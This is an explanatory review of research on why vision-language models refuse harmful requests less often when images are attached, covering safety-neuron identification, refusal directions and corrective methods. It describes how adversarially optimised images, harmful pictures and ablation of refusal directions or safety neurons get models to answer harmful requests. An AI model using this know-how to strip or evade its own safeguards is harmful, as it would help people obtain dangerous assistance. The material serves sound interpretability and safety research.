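# Do image inputs suppress the safety neurons of vision-language models?

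## Refusal in models that read both text and images

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also accepts images. Developers train the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, such as help with a violent crime. This training mostly works when the request is only text, but it works less reliably when an image is attached. A model may then answer a request that it refuses as plain text, or answer when the text is harmless and the image supplies the harmful part.

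Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, put 472 harmful requests to ten VLMs, with and without images, and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply was a refusal. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of the requests as text alone and 76.9% when a related harmful picture came with them. Qwen3-VL-2B, a smaller model from the same company, refused more often with the picture, rising from 85.6% to 95.6%. Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the requests whatever the image. Images therefore reduce refusals in some models but not in many others, and an explanation must also account for models that become stricter. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, report that attacks on an older model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, succeed more often when the harmful content is in the picture instead of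 the text.

One explanation is that the image weakens the internal activity that normally leads to refusal, so the model processes a harmful request as if it were benign. Testing this requires measuring and changing that activity, which outsiders can do only with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. Almost all the evidence therefore comes from these models and may not apply to closed ones.

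### How an image enters the language model

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network, and a language model, called the backbone. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers, or vector, for each. The connecting network converts these vectors into the format that the backbone uses for text tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In Qwen3-VL, a two-layer network compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into a single visual token (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors go into the backbone's context like the embedding of any other token.

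From there on, image and word tokens pass through the same layers and neurons, so it makes sense to ask whether the neurons that produce refusal for text are less active when an image is present.

An image token can take any value that the connecting network produces, whereas a word token always starts from one of a fixed set of vectors, one for each entry in the vocabulary. Ding and colleagues (2024), whose work Zou and colleagues summarise, argue that image tokens get past safety training because that training fits the backbone to the fixed set.

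The three-part design has variants. LLaVA-1.5, the subject of much of the earlier safety research, has one of the simplest designs, which *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes as a direct bridge between an encoder and a language model. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the image tokens in the first three layers of the backbone. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that has no encoder and uses a single matrix to turn raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into tokens.

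Models also differ in when images enter their training. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) distinguishes late fusion, where developers add vision to a language model already trained on text, from early fusion, where the training data include images from the first step. Qwen2.5-VL uses late fusion, starting from the pretrained Qwen2.5 language model (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team first trained only the connecting network, then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens. According to *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), the newer open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash include images in the training of the base model.

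The difference matters here because suppression could be a by-product of adding images to a model already trained on text. The image tokens might disturb what the model had learned about handling harmful requests, and a model trained on images from the start might not have the problem. Any such finding would also apply to fewer models over time. In experiments with models of up to 3.5 billion parameters, Liew and colleagues found that late fusion reduces text performance by about the same amount at every size, while its advantage in vision shrinks as models grow.

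Developers use the word "native" for models that learned from both text and images, but it has no settled meaning. Li and colleagues class Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 as adapted models with a grafted encoder. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts all three as native because their backbones process images and text jointly. The Gemma Team calls all of Gemma 4 natively multimodal, though every size except the 12-billion-parameter one has a frozen vision encoder. The reliability of any comparison between "native" and "adapted" models therefore depends on how the models were classified.

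### The residual stream and the feed-forward neuron

Inside the backbone, every token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer revises it by addition, in two steps. With h for the vector at one position:

h′ = h + Attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The feed-forward step works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so any effect an image has on the model's reply must pass through attention at some layer.

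Most searches for safety neurons look in the feed-forward block. In current models this block is usually gated. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the many that use the common variety, SwiGLU. Each neuron in such a block has three weight vectors: a gate vector g, an input vector u and an output vector d. For an incoming vector x (the residual stream after rescaling), the neuron's activation is

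a = σ(g · x) × (u · x)

and the neuron adds a × d to the residual stream. The function σ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones to nearly zero. If x points away from g, the gate is shut and the neuron contributes almost nothing. If the gate is open, the size and sign of the contribution depend on u · x.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, adding its output vector in one context and subtracting it in another. A lower activation is therefore not always a weaker signal. If a neuron promotes refusal when its activation is strongly negative, its contribution weakens as the activation rises towards zero.

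A safety neuron is one whose activity helps to cause the refusal of harmful requests. Researchers establish this by changing the activity and observing the effect on refusal, but they define neurons differently. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, use the activation a above, the value just before multiplication by the output vector. Li and colleagues count the gate and input branches separately, and also include single channels in the outputs of the feed-forward block and of attention. The two groups' counts of safety neurons are therefore hard to compare. For text, Li and colleagues find safety neurons mostly in the gates of the middle layers.

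In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) count 352,256 feed-forward neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with 11,008 in each of 32 layers. They recorded activations on 23,000 pairs of images and descriptions and found that some neurons respond mainly to image tokens, some mainly to words, and some to both. For example, one neuron responded both to a picture of doughnuts and to text about them. A neuron that detects harm in words might therefore also detect it in pictures, or it might respond only to words. If it responds only to words, it will be inactive when the harm is in the picture, even though the image hasn't suppressed it.

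### The refusal direction

Single neurons are one way to look for refusal. The other is to look for a direction in the space of residual-stream vectors. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models, all of them text-only, with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, and took the difference of the averages:

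r = (mean of x over harmful instructions) − (mean of x over harmless instructions)

This gives one candidate for each layer and token position, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal on held-out instructions. Two interventions provided the causal evidence, since the difference of averages shows only that the model represents the two sets of instructions differently. When they removed the component of every residual-stream vector along r, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added r at a single layer, the models refused harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

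Later work also finds that such a direction controls refusal, but that there is more than one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found several that work independently of each other, as well as cones of directions that all control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, extracted a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, covering safety refusals but also incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed clearly, but adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. If a model refuses fewer harmful requests, it may therefore be refusing all kinds of requests less often, and a test that contains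 only harmful requests will not show this.

The most important revision for VLMs may be the separation of recognising harm from refusing. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose results *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and a different one for refusal at the tokens after it. Some attacks weakened refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that the refusal decision in OLMo-3, the one model with a full causal test, depended on a narrow signal of harm and hardly at all on the broader moral content that the model uses to judge right and wrong. Llama-3.1-8B appeared to use the broader content too, so the result is not general. If recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps, an image could interfere with either one,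 and a model that answers a harmful request may still have recognised the harm.

### Four kinds of image input

"Adding an image" covers four quite different experiments.

| Input | What the text holds | What the image holds | What a fall in refusal could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant or blank image | The whole harmful request | Nothing relevant | The mere presence of image tokens |
| Related harmful picture | The whole request, or only a reference to the picture | A harmful object or scene | A new framing of the request, or a failure to recognise harm in pictures |
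| Harmful words drawn in the picture | Often only a neutral instruction | The request in writing | A failure to treat written words in an image like typed ones |
| Optimised image | A harmful request | A pattern of pixels that an attacker computed to cause failure | Any weakness that the attacker's search happened to find |

The same model can refuse at different rates depending on the image. Li and colleagues kept the full harmful request in the text and changed only the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of requests without an image, 85.2% with a blank image, 90.9% with a harmless photograph, 82.6% with harmful words drawn in the picture, and 76.9% with a harmful picture. Since a harmless photograph made almost no difference, the drop with a harmful picture had something to do with what the picture showed. In about half of the cases where the harmful picture turned a refusal into an answer,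 the model mentioned the image before complying.

Related pictures need care because the text beside them varies. If the text states the whole request, the model has everything it needs to refuse without the picture. If the text only refers to the picture, the model has to recognise the harm visually and connect it with the words. Studies of drawn words vary in the same way. Li and colleagues' figure of 82.6% comes from drawn words beside a full typed request, whereas in *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of refusal in VLMs, the typed prompt is always "Describe the image" and the instruction appears only in the picture.

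Optimised images are the weakest evidence about ordinary failures. An attacker adjusts the pixels until the model complies. Niu and colleagues (2024), whom Zou and colleagues cite, computed a single pattern meant to work across many prompts and pictures. Such an image may well suppress safety neurons, which would show that suppression is possible. But the search keeps any pixel change that makes the model comply, and an everyday photograph need not affect the model in the same way.

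### The suppression hypothesis

With these terms in place, the suppression hypothesis comes apart into three claims:

1. For the same harmful request, safety neurons are less active when an image is present than when it is absent.
2. The pattern of activity that results resembles the pattern that benign requests produce.
3. This change causes the failure to refuse, so that restoring the activity would restore refusal.

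None of these claims guarantees the next. Safety neurons could become less active while the overall activation pattern is unlike any the model produces for text, benign or harmful. Or the pattern could resemble the one for benign text while the failure originates elsewhere, for instance in a later layer that turns the recognition of harm into a refusal. Testing the causal claim requires an intervention, because a correlation between activity and refusal, however strong, cannot establish causation.

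Testing the first claim also requires defining two of its terms. Since a gated neuron's activation can be negative, "less active" has to mean a weaker push towards refusal, not just a smaller number. "The same request" is clear only when the text states the whole request. When the harmful content is in the picture, researchers have to construct a text-only counterpart, as Zou and colleagues do by replacing the picture with a caption. The result then depends partly on how much of the harmful content the caption describes. Zou and colleagues also measure whole residual-stream vectors, not single neurons, so their results bear more directly on the resemblance to benign requests than on the activity of safety neurons.

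The same failures have three rival explanations that do not involve suppression. The first is that the image moves the model's whole state out of the region where refusal learned from text works properly, although the harm can still be detected in that state. The second, which Li and colleagues favour, is that refusal depends mainly on words and that harm in a picture has no comparable way to trigger it. The third is that any image, even an empty one, can make a model stricter or more lenient on all requests, as *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports.

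## How safety neurons are identified

To measure whether an image suppresses safety neurons, researchers first need a list of those neurons, and they compile it in different ways. Some look for neurons that are more active on harmful requests, while others remove neurons and check whether the model refuses less often. The resulting lists differ in how many neurons they include and where those neurons are in the model, so any claim that images suppress "the safety neurons" depends on which list it uses.

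### Removing neurons from text models

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, define a neuron as one row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention. (This is a separate team from the one that found distinct directions for harm and refusal.) To score a neuron n on a harmful request x, they set its weights to zero and measure how far the layer's output h moves:

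importance(n, x) = ‖h(x) without n − h(x)‖

A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its importance exceeds a fixed threshold on every request in a set of harmful requests. Calculating the importance of a feed-forward neuron doesn't require running the model again. The neuron adds a × d to the residual stream, so its importance is |a| × ‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of the vector d. For attention neurons, Zhao and colleagues use an approximation.

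The method was tested on three text-only chat models. In Llama2-7B-Chat, switching off the neurons it identified, about 0.5% of the total, raised the average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2%. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 6.0%. The average score on two tests of knowledge and mathematics fell from 36.5 to 34.8 with the identified neurons off, and to 35.6 with the random neurons off. The results for Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B were similar.

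Because the search uses only harmful requests, it can't distinguish neurons that respond to harm from neurons that contribute to every English sentence. The small loss of general ability suggests that the model can do without most of the selected neurons on ordinary tasks, but it doesn't show that they specialise in harm. Zhao and colleagues also ran the search in five languages and found that the lists typically overlapped by less than 30%. They conclude that each language has its own safety neurons, but the overlap would also be low if each list contained many neurons that process that particular language. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), also on text models, reports a very small set of neurons that regulates safety across languages. The two findings are compatible if the larger list for each language includes this small shared set.

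Some recent work goes further and finds single neurons whose suppression is enough to stop a language model from refusing.

### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, compare two versions of a model on the same text instead of comparing two sets of requests. They took Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, trained each on ordinary conversations, and then trained it further to prefer harmless answers. Both versions processed the same replies to 200 prompts, which gave about 40,000 activations per neuron. The change score is the typical size of the difference:

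change score = √( average over reply tokens of (a after safety training − a before)² )

Few neurons changed much. In Llama2-7B, only 876 of about 340,000 had a change score above 0.1.

A large change score doesn't show that a neuron affects safety, so Chen and colleagues added a causal test called dynamic activation patching. While the less safe model writes a reply, the safer model processes the same text. Before each new token, the researchers copy the safer model's activations for the chosen neurons into the less safe model. Copying the activations of about 5% of neurons restored more than 90% of the safety gain. The effect weakened rapidly for neurons lower in the ranking. Repeating the training with five random seeds gave lists of neurons that overlapped by more than 95%.

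This shows that the activity of these neurons is enough to make a less safe model much safer, but not that the safer model needs them. The set is also large, at around 20,000 neurons, and not exclusive to safety. Chen and colleagues ran the same search on models trained to be helpful and found around 15,000 of the same neurons. In Llama2-7B, copying the helpful model's activations on those shared neurons into the safe model made its replies both more helpful and more harmful. If an image changes the activity of such neurons, it may therefore be changing how the model balances helpfulness and harmlessness in general, rather than specifically how it handles harm.

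The text-model studies also disagree about where safety neurons are. Zhao and colleagues find 77% of them in attention in Llama2-7B-Chat, and switching off the safety neurons in the first ten layers almost completely breaks that model's safety. Chen and colleagues, who search only feed-forward blocks, find them mostly in the deep layers of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, but in the first and last layers of Gemma-7B. Part of the disagreement must come from what each group counts as a neuron.

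Comparing two versions of a VLM requires a copy of the model from before safety training, but developers often release only the finished one.

### Contrast and subtraction

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) and *SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) both study VLMs, and *SafeNexus* also covers audio. Both work with a single model and contrast two sets of inputs. They consider only feed-forward neurons and follow almost the same steps.

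For each neuron i they average the activation over a set of inputs D, multiply by the neuron's output vector, and take the length of the result:

score(i, D) = ‖(average of aᵢ over D) × dᵢ‖

They compute this once for harmful inputs and once for benign ones. In each layer they keep the 3% of neurons with the highest scores on each set, and then subtract:

safety neurons = top 3% on harmful inputs, minus those also in the top 3% on benign inputs

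The score resembles the feed-forward importance that Zhao and colleagues use, except that it averages over inputs first. The subtraction is meant to remove neurons that are active on all inputs. Shi and colleagues also divide each score by the layer's total, which does not change the ranking within a layer.

In an example of the selection with invented numbers, a layer has five neurons, and the top two stand in for the top 3%.

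| Neuron | Average activation, harmful | Average activation, benign | Length of output vector | Score, harmful | Score, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.85 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The top two neurons are A and B on harmful inputs, and A and C on benign inputs. Subtracting the benign set from the harmful set leaves B as the only safety neuron.

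The method misses D, whose activation is twelve times higher on harmful inputs, because D's output vector is short. It can also miss a neuron like E if E's activation is +3 on half of the harmful requests and −3 on the other half, because the average is zero even though E contributes strongly every time. This could happen in a real model, since a gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative.

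The cut-off can also admit neurons that are nearly as active on benign inputs, because the method checks only whether a neuron falls above or below the cut-off and ignores the size of the difference. If B's score on benign inputs were 1.1 instead of 0.4, B would still fall just below C and count as a safety neuron.

Yu and colleagues run the procedure separately for text, images and audio, and keep the neurons that appear in all three lists. Their harmful set is 472 jailbreak requests, and they don't check whether the model refused them. This matters for the image list because their Qwen model gives a harmful answer 51.2% of the time on the text-and-image requests in the benchmark the set comes from. Neurons that are highly active across such a set could just as well be active while the model complies. Shi and colleagues describe their harmful inputs as ones that trigger refusal, which is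 closer to what is needed to find safety neurons.

Both groups then mask the selected neurons and find that attack success rises far more than when they mask random ones. They also fine-tune the selected neurons to make the model safer, but the resulting improvement is weaker evidence that the search found the right neurons. In Shi and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuning the selected neurons reduced attack success on requests whose harm was mainly in the image from 30.7% to 6.2%, while fine-tuning the same number of random neurons in the same layers reduced it to 7.7%.

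### Probing and patching one neuron at a time

Li and colleagues use a longer procedure that ends with a separate causal test of each neuron. For the text search, they start with 900 harmful requests and 900 safe ones and record the model's reply to each. A list of 17 refusal phrases catches the obvious refusals, and GPT-4o checks the remaining replies for subtler ones. They keep only the harmful requests that the model refused and the safe requests that it answered for the next step.

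Li and colleagues then train a linear probe for each layer and component. A probe is a simple classifier, here one that predicts from the activations at the last input token whether a request belongs to the refused or the answered group. They also compute how far apart the two groups are on each neuron, using a standard measure called Cohen's d:

d = (average activation on refused harmful requests − average on answered safe requests) / pooled standard deviation

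Each neuron's score is the absolute value of d, with the sign of the neuron's weight in the probe. Neurons whose scores are more than three standard deviations from their layer's average become candidates. This selects between 1,800 and 2,300 of about a million neurons, and the causal test is run on the top 500.

In that test, the researchers run the model on 250 harmful requests, replace one neuron's activation with its average over a separate set of safe requests, and measure how much the model's tendency to refuse falls. They get a quick estimate of that tendency by adding up the probabilities of all first tokens that open a standard refusal.

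The replacement value matters because many neurons are never near zero in normal use, so setting one to zero can put the model in a state that no real input produces. The safe average is a realistic value, and patching a single neuron to it changed the length of the residual-stream vector by less than 0.5% on average. This patching also fits the suppression hypothesis better than the other interventions, because it shows how refusal changes when one neuron is moved to its benign level.

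Almost any change to a network shifts its output a little, so Li and colleagues patch 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, spread across the layers in the same proportions. A candidate's result is then

Z = (its average effect − average effect of the controls) / standard deviation of the control effects

They convert Z into a p-value, the probability that a control neuron would show an effect at least as large. With 500 candidates and the usual 5% cut-off, about 25 would pass by chance. To limit these false positives, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k/500. It accepts every neuron up to the last rank that meets its limit, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries at about 5%. A confirmed neuron must also reduce refusal when patched, and the direction of its effect must agree with the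 probe.

The p-values assume that the control effects are normally distributed. If extreme effects are more common than under a normal distribution, the procedure will confirm too many neurons, and 300 controls are rather few for checking how common they are.

### Self-repair and repeated searches

Removing one component at a time can miss important ones because the rest of the network may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) found that after part of a language model was removed, later parts made up some of the loss. The paper points out that a component's measured importance therefore reflects both what it does in the intact network and how the network responds to its removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes the compensation as imperfect and noisy, and traces part of it to a small set of neurons that erase the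 output of earlier components.

Suppose a model refuses whenever the total push towards refusal exceeds 2, and neurons P and Q each contribute 3. Removing either one leaves 3, so the model still refuses. A search that removes neurons one at a time would identify neither as important, although removing both would end refusal.

Li and colleagues respond by running the search for three rounds. Before each later round, they fix all confirmed neurons at their safe averages and repeat the whole procedure on the altered model, with new probes and new controls. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds confirmed 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across ten VLMs, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the eventual total, which ranged from 48 to 130 neurons per model.

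Three rounds may not be enough for every model. In Gemma-4-31B the counts were 64, 29 and 30, so the last round found about as many neurons as the one before it. Repetition also can't find neurons like P and Q, because neither shows an effect in the first round. The researchers would silence neither, and the second round would start from the same model. The method works only when compensation is incomplete, so that at least one of the neurons shows some effect. Rushing and Nanda's finding that self-repair is imperfect suggests that this is often the case, but the counts are still best read as lower limits.

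What the later rounds find is also open to question. Li and colleagues describe these neurons as backups that stay dormant while the main ones are active. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation usually doesn't involve anything switching on. They studied four text models that judge statements true or false, and varied the strength of the main neurons' signal in steps. The contribution E of a later component followed a straight line:

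E(λ) = own + γ × λ

λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the true-or-false signal is gone, and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is the component's contribution at λ = 0, and γ measures how strongly the component depends on the main neurons. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight. For example, with invented values of 0.5 for "own" and −1 for γ, it contributes −0.5 in the intact model, which works against the correct answer, and +0.5 once the signal is gone. A researcher who measured it only after the signal was removed would mistake it for a backup that had just become active.

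Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The proportion could differ among other components, because Ahmad and colleagues picked ones whose outputs relate to words such as "true" and "false".

None of these studies has tested whether refusal works the same way. If it does, some of the neurons from Li and colleagues' second and third rounds may oppose refusal in an intact model, and lower activity in those neurons when an image is present would make refusal more likely. A test of suppression would therefore benefit from reporting first-round neurons separately.

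The same work shows that ablation methods aren't interchangeable. Setting a neuron to zero, to its overall average, or to its value on another input removes different amounts of signal, and the amounts vary by prompt. Replacing a neuron's activation on a harmful request with its average on safe requests should come close to a full reversal (λ near −1), while using its average over harmful and safe requests together would be nearer to λ = 0. Two studies could therefore ablate the same neuron and report effects of different sizes.

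### What each method can establish

| Study | How it selects neurons | How it tests them | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Large contribution on every harmful request | Sets the whole group to zero | The model needs the group in order to refuse |
| Chen and colleagues | Activity that changed with safety training | Copies activity from a safer model | The activity is enough to make a less safe model safer |
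| Shi and colleagues, Yu and colleagues | Large contribution on harmful inputs only | Masks the whole group | Selective activity, and a need for the group |
| Li and colleagues | Activity that separates refused from answered requests | Sets each neuron to its benign average | Each neuron helps to cause refusal at realistic activity levels |

Selective activity is the weakest of these findings. A neuron that responds to mentions of weapons will be more active on harmful requests whether or not refusal depends on it. Masking gives stronger evidence, but masking a whole group shows only that refusal depends on some of its neurons, not necessarily all of them.

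Li and colleagues' test is the most informative for the suppression hypothesis because it patches neurons one by one and uses realistic values, but it can't separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse. Patching a neuron that supplies the information that a request concerns a weapon will reduce refusal, just as patching a neuron closer to the decision would. None of these tests shows that an image causes a failure by acting on the neurons, which takes a further step called causal mediation.

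### Random controls and general damage

All of these studies compare their chosen neurons with random ones, which usually match them in number and often in layer, but not in the size of their contribution. A search that ranks neurons by contribution picks some of the largest contributors in the network, so masking them disturbs the model more than masking typical neurons does. This could explain some of the difference in attack success.

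Li and colleagues' controls have a related weakness. Candidates are neurons whose activity differs sharply between harmful and safe requests, so patching them to their average activity on safe requests changes them a lot. The controls come from outside that pool, and patching will hardly change many of them. A stricter control would use neurons that patching changes as much as it changes the candidates.

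General damage can also look like a loss of safety. *Minimal neuron ablation triggers catastrophic collapse in the language core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2025) ranked the neurons of two VLMs by importance and masked them, starting with the most important. Masking five feed-forward neurons in the language backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B, or four in the most extreme case, made the model collapse and produce repeated characters or nothing at all. InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B collapsed only after between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons were masked, depending on the objects in the pictures.

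A collapsed model doesn't refuse, so if researchers count every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even an empty reply counts. For LLaVA, the ranking used only activation size, and the same five neurons ranked highest for all ten kinds of object. Subtracting neurons that are also active on benign inputs should remove neurons like these. Zhao and colleagues' search has no such step, so the tests of general ability matter more for it.

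A single test of general ability may miss damage caused by masking neurons. As Lu and colleagues masked the first few neurons in LLaVA, its descriptions matched the pictures less and less, but its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, stayed stable. Li and colleagues tested both perplexity and knowledge. Ablating their text safety neurons changed perplexity by at most 2% in seven of ten models and by 7.4% in the worst case. Knowledge scores changed by at most 0.3 percentage points in the seven models given that test, so broad damage is unlikely to explain the loss of refusal in those models.

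### Losing the phrase or losing the decision

A model can stop producing the phrase "I cannot help with that" and still decline, for example by giving only a warning. If ablating neurons removes the stock phrase but not the refusal, a search based on phrases will wrongly identify those neurons as controlling refusal when they control only wording. Li and colleagues' causal test is susceptible to this error because it measures the probability of words that open a standard refusal. Zhao and colleagues also use keywords to score attack success, so their 87.2% success rate for Llama2-7B-Chat may overstate how often the model gave real help.

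Li and colleagues checked for the problem by scoring the same ablations in two ways. They divided the fall in refusals according to GPT-4o by the fall according to the list of phrases:

ratio = fall in judged refusals / fall in refusal phrases

The ratio divides the drop in judged refusals by the drop in refusal phrases, so it is near 1 when the model stops refusing as often as it loses the phrase, and near 0 when it mostly loses the phrase but still refuses. On 472 harmful text requests, the ratio ranged from 0.09 in Qwen3.5-9B to 1.88 in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, where judged refusals fell almost twice as much as phrases.

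The ratio also depends on the requests. For Gemma-4-31B it was 0.97 on those 472 requests but 0.09 on another set of 200, where refusal phrases fell by 23.5 points and judged refusals by only 2. Li and colleagues conclude that ablation affected the decision in eight of the ten models. That is a generous reading, since it includes Qwen3-VL-32B, where judged refusals fell by only 0.37 times as much as refusal phrases.

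Neurons that control only the refusal phrase are of little use for testing the suppression hypothesis, because an image could make them less active while the model still refuses in other words. The safety neurons identified in models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a ratio of 0.85, and Qwen3-VL-2B, with 1.12, are more useful.

### When the two sets differ in more than harm

A search that contrasts harmful with benign inputs can also find neurons that respond to other differences between the two sets. In the VLM studies, the two sets usually come from different datasets. Shi and colleagues take harmful requests from a multilingual safety benchmark and benign ones from MMBench, a general multiple-choice test of image understanding. Their search could therefore find neurons that respond to the multiple-choice format or the style of the pictures.

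Recording what the model does reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues describe their probe as separating active from inactive safety states rather than harmful from safe content. But the refused requests in their data are all harmful and the answered ones are all safe, so a probe could still succeed by detecting content alone. Harmful requests that the model answered would help to distinguish safety state from content, but the procedure discards them. The patching stage gives some protection, because patching a neuron that only detects a topic or a style shouldn't change whether the model refuses.

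Closer matching is possible. In the work on true and false statements, Ahmad and colleagues paired every true statement with a false one that kept the same subject and wording and changed only the fact asserted. A safety version would pair requests that differ in a single word or detail that makes one of them harmful. Chen and colleagues avoid the matching problem by giving both versions of the model the same text, but their comparison then captures everything that the safety training changed.

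The matching is harder with pictures. Li and colleagues pair every picture with the same neutral instruction, which asks for the steps of the activity shown, so the text can't reveal whether the picture is harmful. But about 82% of the 2,417 harmful pictures come from a single safety dataset, while the safe ones come from three general photo collections.

The search also needs a model that refuses often enough to study. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 5.7% of these picture-based requests, so the failure to find visual safety neurons in it is very weak evidence that it has none.

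## The view that images make harmful requests look benign inside the model

Zou and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) make the best-known case for suppression, which doesn't depend on a list of safety neurons. They found that adding an image to a harmful request moves its residual-stream vectors towards the region that harmless requests occupy. They argue that the backbone keeps its refusal training, but the request no longer looks harmful enough to trigger a refusal. They call this safety perception distortion.

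### A boundary learned from text

Zou and colleagues examined two older VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They took 160 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark in which the text is innocuous and the harmful content is in the image. Each request had three versions, each with a different kind of image: a generated picture, the harmful words drawn as text, or both together. For comparison, they made the same three versions of 160 ordinary questions about pictures from LLaVA's training data. They left out five of the benchmark's 13 scenarios, including legal and financial advice, because the models mostly answer those requests even as plain text, so an image could weaken refusal only slightly.

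The text-only counterparts replaced each image with a description that the VLM itself wrote, given both the image and the request. For example, a request about "this product" paired with a picture of a weapon became the same request paired with a sentence about a weapon.

For each layer, they then trained a linear classifier to tell harmful from harmless inputs, using the activation at the last input token.

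| Training inputs | Test inputs | Accuracy in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Text only | About 90% |
| With images | With images | About 65% |
| Text only | With images | About 60% |

On inputs with images, the text-trained classifier labelled about 95% of the harmless inputs safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. Almost all its mistakes were harmful inputs labelled safe, which is what the suppression view predicts. A classifier that had only become less reliable would have made mistakes in both directions.

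### Measuring the shift

Zou and colleagues next asked whether the movement goes further when an attack succeeds. They took a safety direction s from text alone. It is close to the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues with the sign reversed, so it points from harmful requests to harmless ones. With x for the activation at the last input token, they defined the image-induced shift for a set of inputs as

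m = (mean of x over inputs with images) − (mean of x over their text-only counterparts)

and compared the two by cosine similarity:

cos(m, s) = (m · s) / (‖m‖ × ‖s‖)

The cosine is 1 if the image moves activations exactly in the safe direction, 0 if it moves them perpendicular to that direction, and −1 if it moves them in the opposite direction.

The cosine was above 0.7 for harmful inputs that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the shift, so it can't show whether an input moved far enough to cross the boundary.

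Zou and colleagues used blank images to test whether the shift comes from moving the harm from the text to the picture. They kept the text-only harmful requests, including the descriptions, and added a blank image to each. The cosine was still positive, and some attacks succeeded. They conclude that part of the shift comes from the presence of an image, whatever it shows. However, they plot attack success only for inputs with images, so we can't tell how much the blank images raised it.

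### Removing only the safety-related part

If the movement along s causes the failure, removing it should restore refusal without harming the model's vision. Zou and colleagues' correction, ShiftDC, does this separately for each input:

1. The VLM writes a description of the image.
2. The model processes the request with the description instead of the image, which gives x(text). The activation with the image is x(image).
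3. The shift is m = x(image) − x(text).
4. The safety-related part of the shift is its projection onto s, which is p = ((m · s) / ‖s‖²) × s.
5. The model continues from x(image) − p.

In an invented two-dimensional example, s = (2, 0), x(text) = (−3, 1) and x(image) = (1, 5). The shift from text to image is (4, 4), and its projection onto s is (4, 0). Subtracting that projection from x(image) gives the corrected activation, (−3, 5). The first coordinate, which stands for safety, returns to its text value of −3, and the second keeps the change the image caused.

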